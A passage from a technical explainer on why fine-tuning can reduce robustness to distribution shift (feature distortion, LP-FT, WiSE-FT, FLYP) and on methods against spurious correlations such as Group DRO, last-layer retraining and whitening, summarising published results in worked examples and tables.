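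Linear probing can only change v, so it has to solve 0.71v = 1, which gives v = 1.41 and overall weights of (1, 1). The second weight is correct even though the fine-tuning data contains no information about it, because the encoder already weights the two coordinates in the right proportion.

Full fine-tuning starts from the same encoder with an untrained head, v = 0, and changes both layers. For the loss ½(vb₁ − 1)², gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) follows these equations:

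dv/dt = (1 − vb₁) · b₁

db₁/dt = (1 − vb₁) · v

db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ makes their right-hand sides equal, so v² − b₁² stays constant during training. It starts at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and both conditions hold at v ≈ 0.88 and b₁ ≈ 1.13. The overall weights are then (1, 0.88 · 0.71), or about (1, 0.62).

This model makes no error on the first axis, but on the input (0, 1) it outputs 0.62 instead of 1. Because b₁ grew from 0.71 to 1.13, a head of v = 0.88 was enough to fit the data. The other encoder weight, b₂, is still 0.71, so the correct output on (0, 1) would require a head of 1.41. Stopping early would increase this error, since the output on (0, 1) is 0.71v and v rises steadily from 0 to 0.88 during training.

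The result depends on where the head starts:

| Head before fine-tuning | Head after fine-tuning | Overall weights after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | (1, 0.62) |
| 1 | 1.13 | (1, 0.80) |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1.94 | (1, 1.37) |

Linear probing finds a head of 1.41. If full fine-tuning starts from there, the error on every example is zero, so both gradients are zero and neither layer changes. This is why the method known as LP-FT trains the head first and then the whole network.

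### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear encoders that turn d input coordinates into k features. It has three main assumptions:

- The source model's features are good: its encoder is within a small distance ε of an ideal one.
- The shift is large. The fine-tuning inputs leave more than k directions uncovered, and the deployment data extends in every direction.
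- The head is untrained, with random or zero initial weights.

Under gradient flow, the error then satisfies the following bound at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(out-of-distribution error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here w\* is the vector of true overall weights, and σ measures how far the deployment data extends in the direction where it extends least. θ is the angle between the encoder's features and the directions missing from the fine-tuning data. Its cosine is zero if some combination of the features lies within the directions that the fine-tuning data covers. φ is the head's starting error, given by φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|, where v₀ is the starting head and v\* is an ideal head.

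The proof follows the same logic as the example. The encoder doesn't change in the uncovered directions, so the error there is low only if the head is nearly ideal. An untrained head has to change a lot to become ideal, and a conserved quantity like v² − b₁² forces the encoder to change with it in the covered directions, which causes errors there. The model therefore has errors in some direction whether or not the head changes a lot. The two-dimensional example has too few dimensions to meet the formal conditions, but substituting its numbers into the bound gives 0.24, below the actual root-mean-square error of 0.38 (for uncorrelated deployment inputs with unit variance in each coordinate).

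If ε is large, the bracket is negative and the bound gives no information. The paper also proves that, as the encoder approaches the ideal one, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning. In-distribution, full fine-tuning does better when the features are imperfect, because no head on the frozen encoder fits the data exactly, while full fine-tuning can adjust the encoder until one does. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, with which linear probing alone would already have no error. The evidence for LP-FT with realistic features is experimental.

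### The experiment on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIP models and networks pretrained on unlabelled images across ten distribution shifts. They chose learning rates and stopping times by in-distribution accuracy, as a developer without deployment data would have to.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
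| Out-of-distribution, average of ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe (FMoW) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Familiar to unfamiliar kinds of the same animals (Living-17) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 to a close re-collection of it (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

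Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The gap was 18 to 24 points on DomainNet, artistic renditions of ImageNet objects (ImageNet-R) and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified (ImageNet-A), and these three account for most of the seven-point average gap. On four of the other shifts, the gap was under five points. LP-FT had the best averages, although linear probing alone slightly beat it on one shift and full fine-tuning beat it on in-distribution satellite images (56.5% against 51.8%).

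Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, two test sets that closely resemble the originals. It also did better when the pretrained features were worse. With an older pretrained model that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% out-of-distribution accuracy on Living-17, compared with 66% for linear probing. Both exceptions fit the theory, which predicts that linear probing does better when the shift is large and the pretrained features are good.

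Further measurements support the proposed mechanism to different degrees. Even when Kumar and colleagues used out-of-distribution test accuracy to choose the stopping time, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that in-distribution features will move more, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model features move in some directions and not at all in others. LP-FT moved both sets of features by about 0.001, which is strong evidence that training the head first reduces how much the encoder changes.

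### Robustness lost over the course of training

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, by Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, tested image networks after every epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Some of the networks had been pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. Effective robustness (accuracy under a distribution shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts) rose early in fine-tuning and then declined. Networks trained from random weights never had much of it.

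Accuracy under the shift kept rising during this decline, but more slowly than the baseline predicted. By the end of training, the advantage over ordinary models had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. At its peak, the most accurate of these models correctly classified 237 images that every model in a large comparison set got wrong. Once trained to convergence, it made predictions much more like those of ordinary models.

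Feature distortion cannot fully explain this loss, because Andreassen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the encoder unchanged. Forgetting the source task doesn't explain it either. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any more of the model's effective robustness.

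### Source models trained on more data

Kumar and colleagues expected the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning to grow as source models improved. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) later reported an extreme case in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, using a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. For each variant, they fine-tuned a model on it and measured the change in accuracy on the other seven. The table gives the averages for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer.

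| Source data | Average before fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million image–caption pairs | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B, two billion pairs | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The models with the most pretraining data were the most robust before fine-tuning and the least robust after it. In a smaller CLIP model, the loss grew from 7.3 points with 100 million image-caption pairs to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with two billion. The collapse occurred only in models pretrained on captions, and small fine-tuning sets made it worse. Fine-tuning on pictures of cars reduced ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to 6.8% for a LAION-2B model, but only from 52.5% to 43.9% for one trained on 100 million pairs.

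An untrained head cannot be the cause here, because all the models in the table had already trained on ImageNet's categories before the experiment and kept that head. Accordingly, LP-FT hardly helped the LAION-2B model, which still lost 37.1 points. When Hwang and colleagues froze the layer whose output had changed most, the loss grew to 50.1 points. They do not identify the mechanism.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings. These results come from stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and a rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points. That would leave it at about 57%, well above the ImageNet model's 44% in the table. Hwang and colleagues still rank LAION-2B and OpenAI's data as the least robust sources under these settings, presumably by the size of the loss rather than by final accuracy.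 The benchmark is therefore good evidence that such models are easy to damage, but weaker evidence that a developer should prefer a source model trained on less data.

### Longer pretraining in language models

A related effect appears in language models, where the question is how long to pretrain on text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and chose the learning rate separately for each. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After it, the copy that had trained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its overall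 performance was about that of a copy from 1.5 trillion tokens. (Narrow fine-tuning can also give language models unintended traits, which is a different problem from losing abilities.)

The saved copies came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models that had trained longer. Past some point, this extra sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

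A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives the network larger weights for the noise to disturb, which costs 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of input coordinates and γ² is the variance of the noise. So the loss after noise changes by at least:

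(2dγ² − σ) · σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term is 0.5. Learning a weak feature of strength 0.2 improves the network without noise but raises the loss after noise by at least 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06. Long pretraining adds more of these weak features.

A smaller learning rate protects pretrained features but may prevent the model from learning the target task. In the controlled experiments, long pretraining eventually worsened in-distribution performance on two of the six tasks and predictions of web text on four, even after Springer and colleagues had chosen the best learning rate for each model. They found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models had seen roughly 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so larger models may be immune to the decline or may not have been trained for long enough to show it.

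### Averaging weights with the source model

One remedy is to undo part of the change after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁, with the same weight of the source model, θ₀:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the source and fine-tuned models. It works on CLIP-like models, which can classify images for the target task even before fine-tuning. The source model tends to do better under a shift, and the fine-tuned model tends to do better on the target distribution. If only the head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, so one model can correct some of the other's errors. Averaging the weights of deep networks usually destroys accuracy. It works here because fine-tuning started from the source weights and the models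 on the straight line between the two sets of weights remain accurate, though why they do is an open question.

With α = 0.5, WiSE-FT raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model on six shifts outside the ImageNet family, and lowered in-distribution accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The method adds no computation when the model is in use. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when a developer has no domain knowledge, because it was close to optimal across a range of their experiments.

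Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights helps only if the pretrained model is already useful for the task. On Camelyon, a two-class tumour detection test, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) measured CLIP's accuracy without fine-tuning at 50.5% in-distribution and 51.6% out-of-distribution, which is close to guessing. Averaging may also fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on partly masked images and found that the midpoint between the two sets of weights was no longer close to the best choice. It suggests that the weights had left the region where straight-line averages stay accurate.

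### Keeping the pretraining objective

Standard fine-tuning replaces CLIP's original training objective with a classification loss. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps the original objective. Its method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a small vulture". Training then updates both the image encoder and the text encoder to make each image's features more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

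Across seven shifts, FLYP was on average 4.2 points more accurate than full fine-tuning out-of-distribution and 1.8 points more accurate in-distribution. It beat LP-FT by more than a point on both. The reason is unclear. Goyal and colleagues got worse results with an ordinary classification loss, even when they used the same captions and updated both encoders. If two images in a batch show the same kind of object, FLYP treats the caption of one as wrong for the other, but correcting this flaw lowered accuracy. The method needs a source model with a text encoder, and training that encoder takes extra computation.

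### How the remedies compare

The revised version of ImageNet-RIB, which includes models from 2025, tests most of these methods together with several that limit change during training. LoRA freezes the source weights and learns a small correction to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets all weights change but penalises changes to those it estimates to be important for the source task. A "model soup" averages the weights of several models, here the source model and three fine-tuned versions of it. One version is fine-tuned in the ordinary way, one with EWC, and one with a penalty for departing from the source model's outputs.

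The table below shows average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the other variants for ViT-B/16. The last column is for a CLIP model that classifies through captions and had no earlier training on ImageNet's categories.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B | LAION-2B, caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 | −37.4 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | not tested |
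| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 | not tested |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −52.5 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 | −13.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 | −23.2 |
| FLYP | not tested | not tested | not tested | −36.6 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 | −18.9 |

For the models pretrained on ImageNet data, the soup did best, and WiSE-FT came close with a third of the soup's training compute or less. Neither prevented the collapse of the LAION-2B models. Linear probing nearly did, but it tends to be less accurate on the target task. LoRA almost prevented the collapse in one LAION-2B model and made it worse in the other, so training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. All of these figures come from the training settings that produced the severe collapse, so the differences between methods could be much smaller with AdamW.

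Such comparisons also depend on when training stops. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) studied small vision transformers that learn their own features while copying a source model's attention maps, the patterns that determine which image patches exchange information. These networks appeared less robust than fine-tuned ones when training stopped as soon as in-distribution accuracy levelled off. When training ran to the end of its schedule, the gap nearly closed in two of three runs. Ponnock measured robustness as out-of-distribution accuracy divided by in-distribution accuracy. This ratio rose with longer training, but effective robustness in the usual sense fell.

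## Why pretraining does not remove spurious correlations in the fine-tuning data

Methods that keep a fine-tuned model close to its source model protect features unrelated to the fine-tuning data. A spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data is harder to deal with because using it lowers the training loss. If 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear over water, gradient descent will make the model rely partly on the water, even if the source model already recognises birds well.

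### Where the starting point stops mattering

Take the earlier cats and dogs, with a background that is right for 90% of the fine-tuning photographs and a shape that is right for 85%. Code each clue as +1 if it points to "cat" and −1 if it points to "dog", and suppose that the two clues err independently within each class. The logistic model with the lowest expected loss is then:

log-odds of "cat" = ln(0.85/0.15) · shape + ln(0.90/0.10) · background ≈ 1.73 · shape + 2.20 · background

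When the clues disagree, the background decides the answer because it has the larger weight. Now suppose pretraining supplied a much better classifier for deployment, with weights (1.73, 0), which ignores the background and is right 85% of the time in every group. The loss has a single minimum, so gradient descent ends at (1.73, 2.20) whether it starts from these weights or from zero. Fine-tuning raises average accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowers worst-group accuracy from 85% to zero.

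Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that the earlier result for squared error also holds for logistic regression if the loss has a minimum. Fine-tuning then preserves the source weights only in directions orthogonal to every fine-tuning input. The photographs contain both backgrounds, so the background is not one of these directions, and the photographs' labels determine its weight.

### Why the easier feature wins

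A large network usually fits its fine-tuning data perfectly. The logistic loss then has no minimum, since larger weights always lower it further, and the theorem does not apply. In a linear model, the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which solves:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use this result to explain a preference for "simple" features, defined as directions in which the data varies most. For example, let the intended feature take the values ±1 and the spurious feature ±5, and let both match the label on every training example. Used alone, the intended feature needs a weight of 1 to satisfy the constraints, and the spurious feature needs only 0.2. The combination with the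 smallest norm gives the intended feature a weight of 1/26 and the spurious feature 5/26. For a positive example, the intended feature then contributes 0.04 to the output and the spurious feature 0.96. If the spurious feature changes sign in deployment, the output becomes −0.92 and the prediction is wrong.

The difference appears from the first step of training. When training starts from zero, the gradient on the spurious weight is five times as large, and the input multiplies that weight by five again, so the spurious feature contributes 25 times as much to the output. The direction of the weights eventually becomes independent of the starting point, but only slowly, so a short fine-tuning run can keep more of the source model's behaviour.

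Deep networks can show the same preference. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. In the training data, each half predicted the label perfectly. On test images with mismatched halves, worst-group accuracy was 0% because the networks used only the digit. The vehicle was just as predictive, so the networks probably used the digit because it was easier to learn.

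### Pretrained models on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet Sketch

To test how far this holds for real models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a baseline of 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-caption pairs. Some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet objects. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the originals, none had effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points. A pretrained model could still be more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than a model trained from scratch, but only by about as much as its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts.

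Sketches and re-collected photographs differ in many ways, so the team also built four shifts by altering ImageNet itself.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint (in-support) | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
| Label shift (in-support) | 500 classes are rare and 500 are common | The frequencies are reversed | Close to zero |
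| Unseen tint (out-of-support) | No tint | All have a random tint | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The pretrained models were two vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg. Training the head before the whole network (LP-FT) made them no more robust to the in-support shifts. This fits the theory, since a good head reduces feature distortion at the start of fine-tuning but does not remove the correlation from the data.

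The result also held for most strengths of the correlation. It failed only when the tint matched the class in 90% of the fine-tuning images, where pretraining gave some effective robustness. Random tints were then so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models generalised better from the few images that broke the correlation.

### Sorting natural shifts image by image

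Cohen-Wang and colleagues also divided three natural variants of ImageNet into an in-support and an out-of-support part. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model to tell ImageNet images from images of the variant, and rescaled its outputs so that the probabilities matched observed frequencies. Bayes' rule then gives the relative density of an image x in the two datasets:

p_ImageNet(x) / p_variant(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(variant | x)] · [P(variant) / P(ImageNet)]

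The second factor corrects for the different sizes of the datasets. An image counted as in-support if the ratio was at least 0.2. For datasets of equal size, this means the classifier gives the image at least a one-in-six probability of coming from ImageNet. Each image received its score from a classifier that had not been trained on it.

On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support images. The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement, but a clear difference remained after the team reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. However, only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions were in-support.

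ImageNet-V2 fits the pattern less well. The classifier put 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images in the out-of-support part, yet pretraining gave very little effective robustness on either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on ImageNet-V2 because its images are harder to classify, not because they are unfamiliar. That is plausible, but it means a classifier's ability to tell two datasets apart does not show that pretraining will help with the shift between them.

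### How far the rule of thumb goes

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with dataset biases. It does not always help with extrapolation. In the tennis ball case, an inherited bias made the pretrained model extrapolate worse than one trained from scratch.

Pretraining does sometimes help with spurious correlations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Tu and colleagues in which pretrained language models were more robust to them because they generalised better from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. This resembles the result with the 90% tint and suggests that a few counterexamples help a pretrained model more than one trained from scratch.

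Another exception is training that stops early or uses a small learning rate. When the team fine-tuned a CLIP model that could already classify the images from captions, these settings preserved effective robustness even with the spurious tint. They also generally lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted images, so a developer choosing settings by in-distribution accuracy would reject them. Averaging the weights of the source and fine-tuned models may be a better compromise, because the source model never trained on the biased data.

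Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and more source data can't overcome dataset biases by themselves. Their evidence mostly concerns effective robustness on ImageNet variants. Worst-group accuracy could respond differently to model size, particularly if larger models learn more from rare examples.

### The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

Research on removing spurious correlations relies heavily on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background, and on the CelebA hair-colour task (blond or not), where the spurious feature is gender.

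| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Women without blond hair | 44% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Men without blond hair | 41% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Women with blond hair | 14% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Men with blond hair | 1% |

The spurious correlations in Waterbirds and CelebA differ in kind. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images. In CelebA, a classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, far below the 85% it would get by never answering "blond". Gender is useful in CelebA mainly as evidence that a man is not blond, so the group at risk of misclassification is blond men, who make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

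### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | g]

Here θ stands for all of the model's weights. Sagawa and colleagues developed a training algorithm for this objective that keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to one. Each step has four parts:

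1. Choose a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the group weights so that they sum to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

With four groups weighted at 0.25 each, η = 0.1 and a loss of 3, the chosen group's weight rises to 0.31. Groups with high losses therefore gain weight until the model fits them better.

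With standard settings, Group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both. Both networks fitted almost every training image, including the rare images of blond men, so no group had a high training loss for Group DRO to reduce. But neither network learned a rule that worked on new images of blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues then raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, so that the models could no longer fit every image. Under this penalty, ordinary training produced models that did poorly on the rare groups, with a worst-group accuracy of 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%.

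Small groups still generalised worse than large ones. To compensate, the team added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. With careful tuning, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. But on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task with negation words as the spurious feature, it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO. Equal sampling fixes the group weights in advance, while Group DRO adjusts them according to how poorly the model fits each group.

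### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found a cheaper method, which they call Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. From held-out images with group labels, keep all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Compute the encoder's features for these images and fit a new head by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
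5. Repeat with ten random samples and average the resulting heads.

Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments for toxicity detection, in which the spurious features are mentions of identity groups. The balanced-subset method trains the whole network on an equal number of examples from each group and discards the rest.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced subset | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
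|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 98.1% | 89.1%, no average given | 91.4%, 93.5% | 92.9%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9%, 95.3% | 85.6%, no average given | 88.9%, 92.9% | 88.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9%, 82.8% | 68.9%, no average given | 77.7%, 81.4% | 74.7%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6%, 92.1% | not tested | 69.9%, 88.9% | 70.1%, 87.2% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches Group DRO, except on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the held-out images, while Group DRO also needs them for the training images. Both methods lower average accuracy, as they must if the spurious feature predicts the label in most of the test data. Ordinary training scored 74.9% on the worst Waterbirds group here but 60.0% in the first experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, so differences of a few points between papers may come from tuning.

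Retraining the last layer also complements pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the two methods, separately and together, on satellite images. The model had to handle images from later years than those in the fine-tuning data and do well in every region of the world. Each method gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, which supports the view that they address different causes of error.

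### What the encoder already contains

A new head can only reweight existing features, so its success shows that the encoder already had usable features for the intended task. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but about 94% with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the same grey-background images. The first network therefore relied on the background even though it had nearly everything it needed to recognise the birds.

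All of these networks started from an ImageNet model, which may have supplied the bird features. The experiments on images with two halves avoid this problem because they used networks trained from scratch. When clothing replaced the vehicles and both halves predicted the label perfectly, the network again scored 0% on its worst group. But a new head trained on balanced data recognised the clothing well from the same features.

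When the digit correlated perfectly with the vehicle in the training images, a new head did not recover the vehicle feature well. When the digit was wrong in 1% of the images, a new head did almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. A few exceptions can therefore be enough for the encoder to learn a difficult feature, even if the original head underweights it. Without any exceptions, the encoder may never learn the feature, in which case no new head can recover it.

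A similar limit appears with texture. A network trained on ImageNet classifies images whose shape and texture conflict by their shape 21.4% of the time. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the network's head on images with altered textures, this share rose to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on those images. Retraining the head also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

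### Group labels and class balance

The main practical objection to both methods is that they need group labels. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested them with little data and a very strong correlation that was also present in the validation data. They found that there were too few minority examples in the validation data to choose between models or tune their settings reliably. An automated method for finding the groups struggled with complex features and severe imbalance.

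Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent method in the tests. It adds altered versions of the training images to break the spurious correlation, and it does not need group labels.

Some of the gain from group methods may also come from balancing the classes. Only 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so an ordinary model may underpredict blond hair in everyone. Correcting this should help blond men even without gender labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that accuracy averaged equally over the two hair colours predicted worst-group accuracy better than ordinary accuracy did. Kirichenko and colleagues' baseline had no class balancing, so the gap between it and the group methods probably overstates the value of knowing the groups.

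### Sixty-four de-biased photographs

The balanced-subset results suggest that a small balanced dataset can work better than a large biased one. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 images, so a balanced subset has at most 224 of the 4,795 training images, but using one raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 89.1%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took this further with CelebA. They selected photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. The editor sometimes changed eye colour or skin tone as well, so they kept only its changes to the hair. They included each original and its edited copy in the dataset, so age, hairstyle and other attributes were equally common in both classes.

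They fine-tuned a CLIP model on 64 of these images. It had higher worst-group accuracy than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and its average accuracy was also high. Models trained from scratch on the edited images also became more robust, but needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy.

The dataset contained no men, so classifying them required extrapolation. The pretrained model did better on men than models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on women. This fits the rule of thumb, since the data removed the bias and pretraining helped with the unfamiliar group. Training on unedited photographs of equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also produced a robust model, though the edited pairs worked better.

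The method takes more effort than collecting 64 images. To choose the training settings, the team averaged results over 32 datasets of this size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. A developer with only 64 labelled photographs could not do this. The developer must also know which attribute to edit and have a tool that can change it without altering others.

### Whitening the features before probing

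Holstege and colleagues try to reduce the preference for easy features without identifying the spurious one. Whitening centres the encoder's features, removes the correlations between them and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. Let λ_k be the original variance in direction k and v_k the head's weight in the whitened coordinates. The usual penalty on the squared weights is then:

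‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

Without whitening, the penalty for using a direction with a variance of 25 is a twenty-fifth of the penalty for using one with a variance of 1. Fitting the head to whitened features replaces this penalty with Σ_k v_k², which weights all directions equally.

Whitening can help only if the intended and spurious features disagree on some training examples. If they always agree, as in the max-margin example above, all the data lies on a single line and the classifier is the same with or without whitening. If they agree 90% of the time, whitening can change the classifier substantially. Holstege and colleagues derive limits for a model with one intended feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. With their simulation settings, where the spurious feature is five times as large as the intended one, the intended feature contributes about 0.97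 to the output and the spurious feature about 0.02.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe by 13.5 points. It also helped significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Combined with last-layer retraining, whitening gave a significant gain only on Waterbirds. Whitening relies on the spurious feature lying in the directions of high variance, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not hold for the negation words in MultiNLI. In other tasks, the intended feature could be the easier one to learn, and whitening would then weaken it.

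### Training against spurious descriptions

With a model that classifies through captions, a developer can describe a suspected spurious feature in words. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet without such a description. They used FLYP, which keeps CLIP's original training objective, and tested the model on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by less than a point for birds on their usual backgrounds, but lowered it by 4.4 points for waterbirds on land and 4.9 for landbirds on water. Keeping the pretraining objective did not stop fine-tuning from making the model rely more on backgrounds.

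StarFT adds a second term to FLYP's loss. It uses a language model to generate spurious descriptions, such as "in the mountains", and appends them to the captions of the ImageNet classes. For each image, the new term trains the fine-tuned model to match the source model's probability distribution over the altered captions of the wrong classes. This discourages the fine-tuned model from forming new associations between the classes and those backgrounds, but it does not remove associations that the source model already had.

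| Model, fine-tuned on ImageNet except for the first | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 25.9% | 87.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 27.1% | 85.6% |
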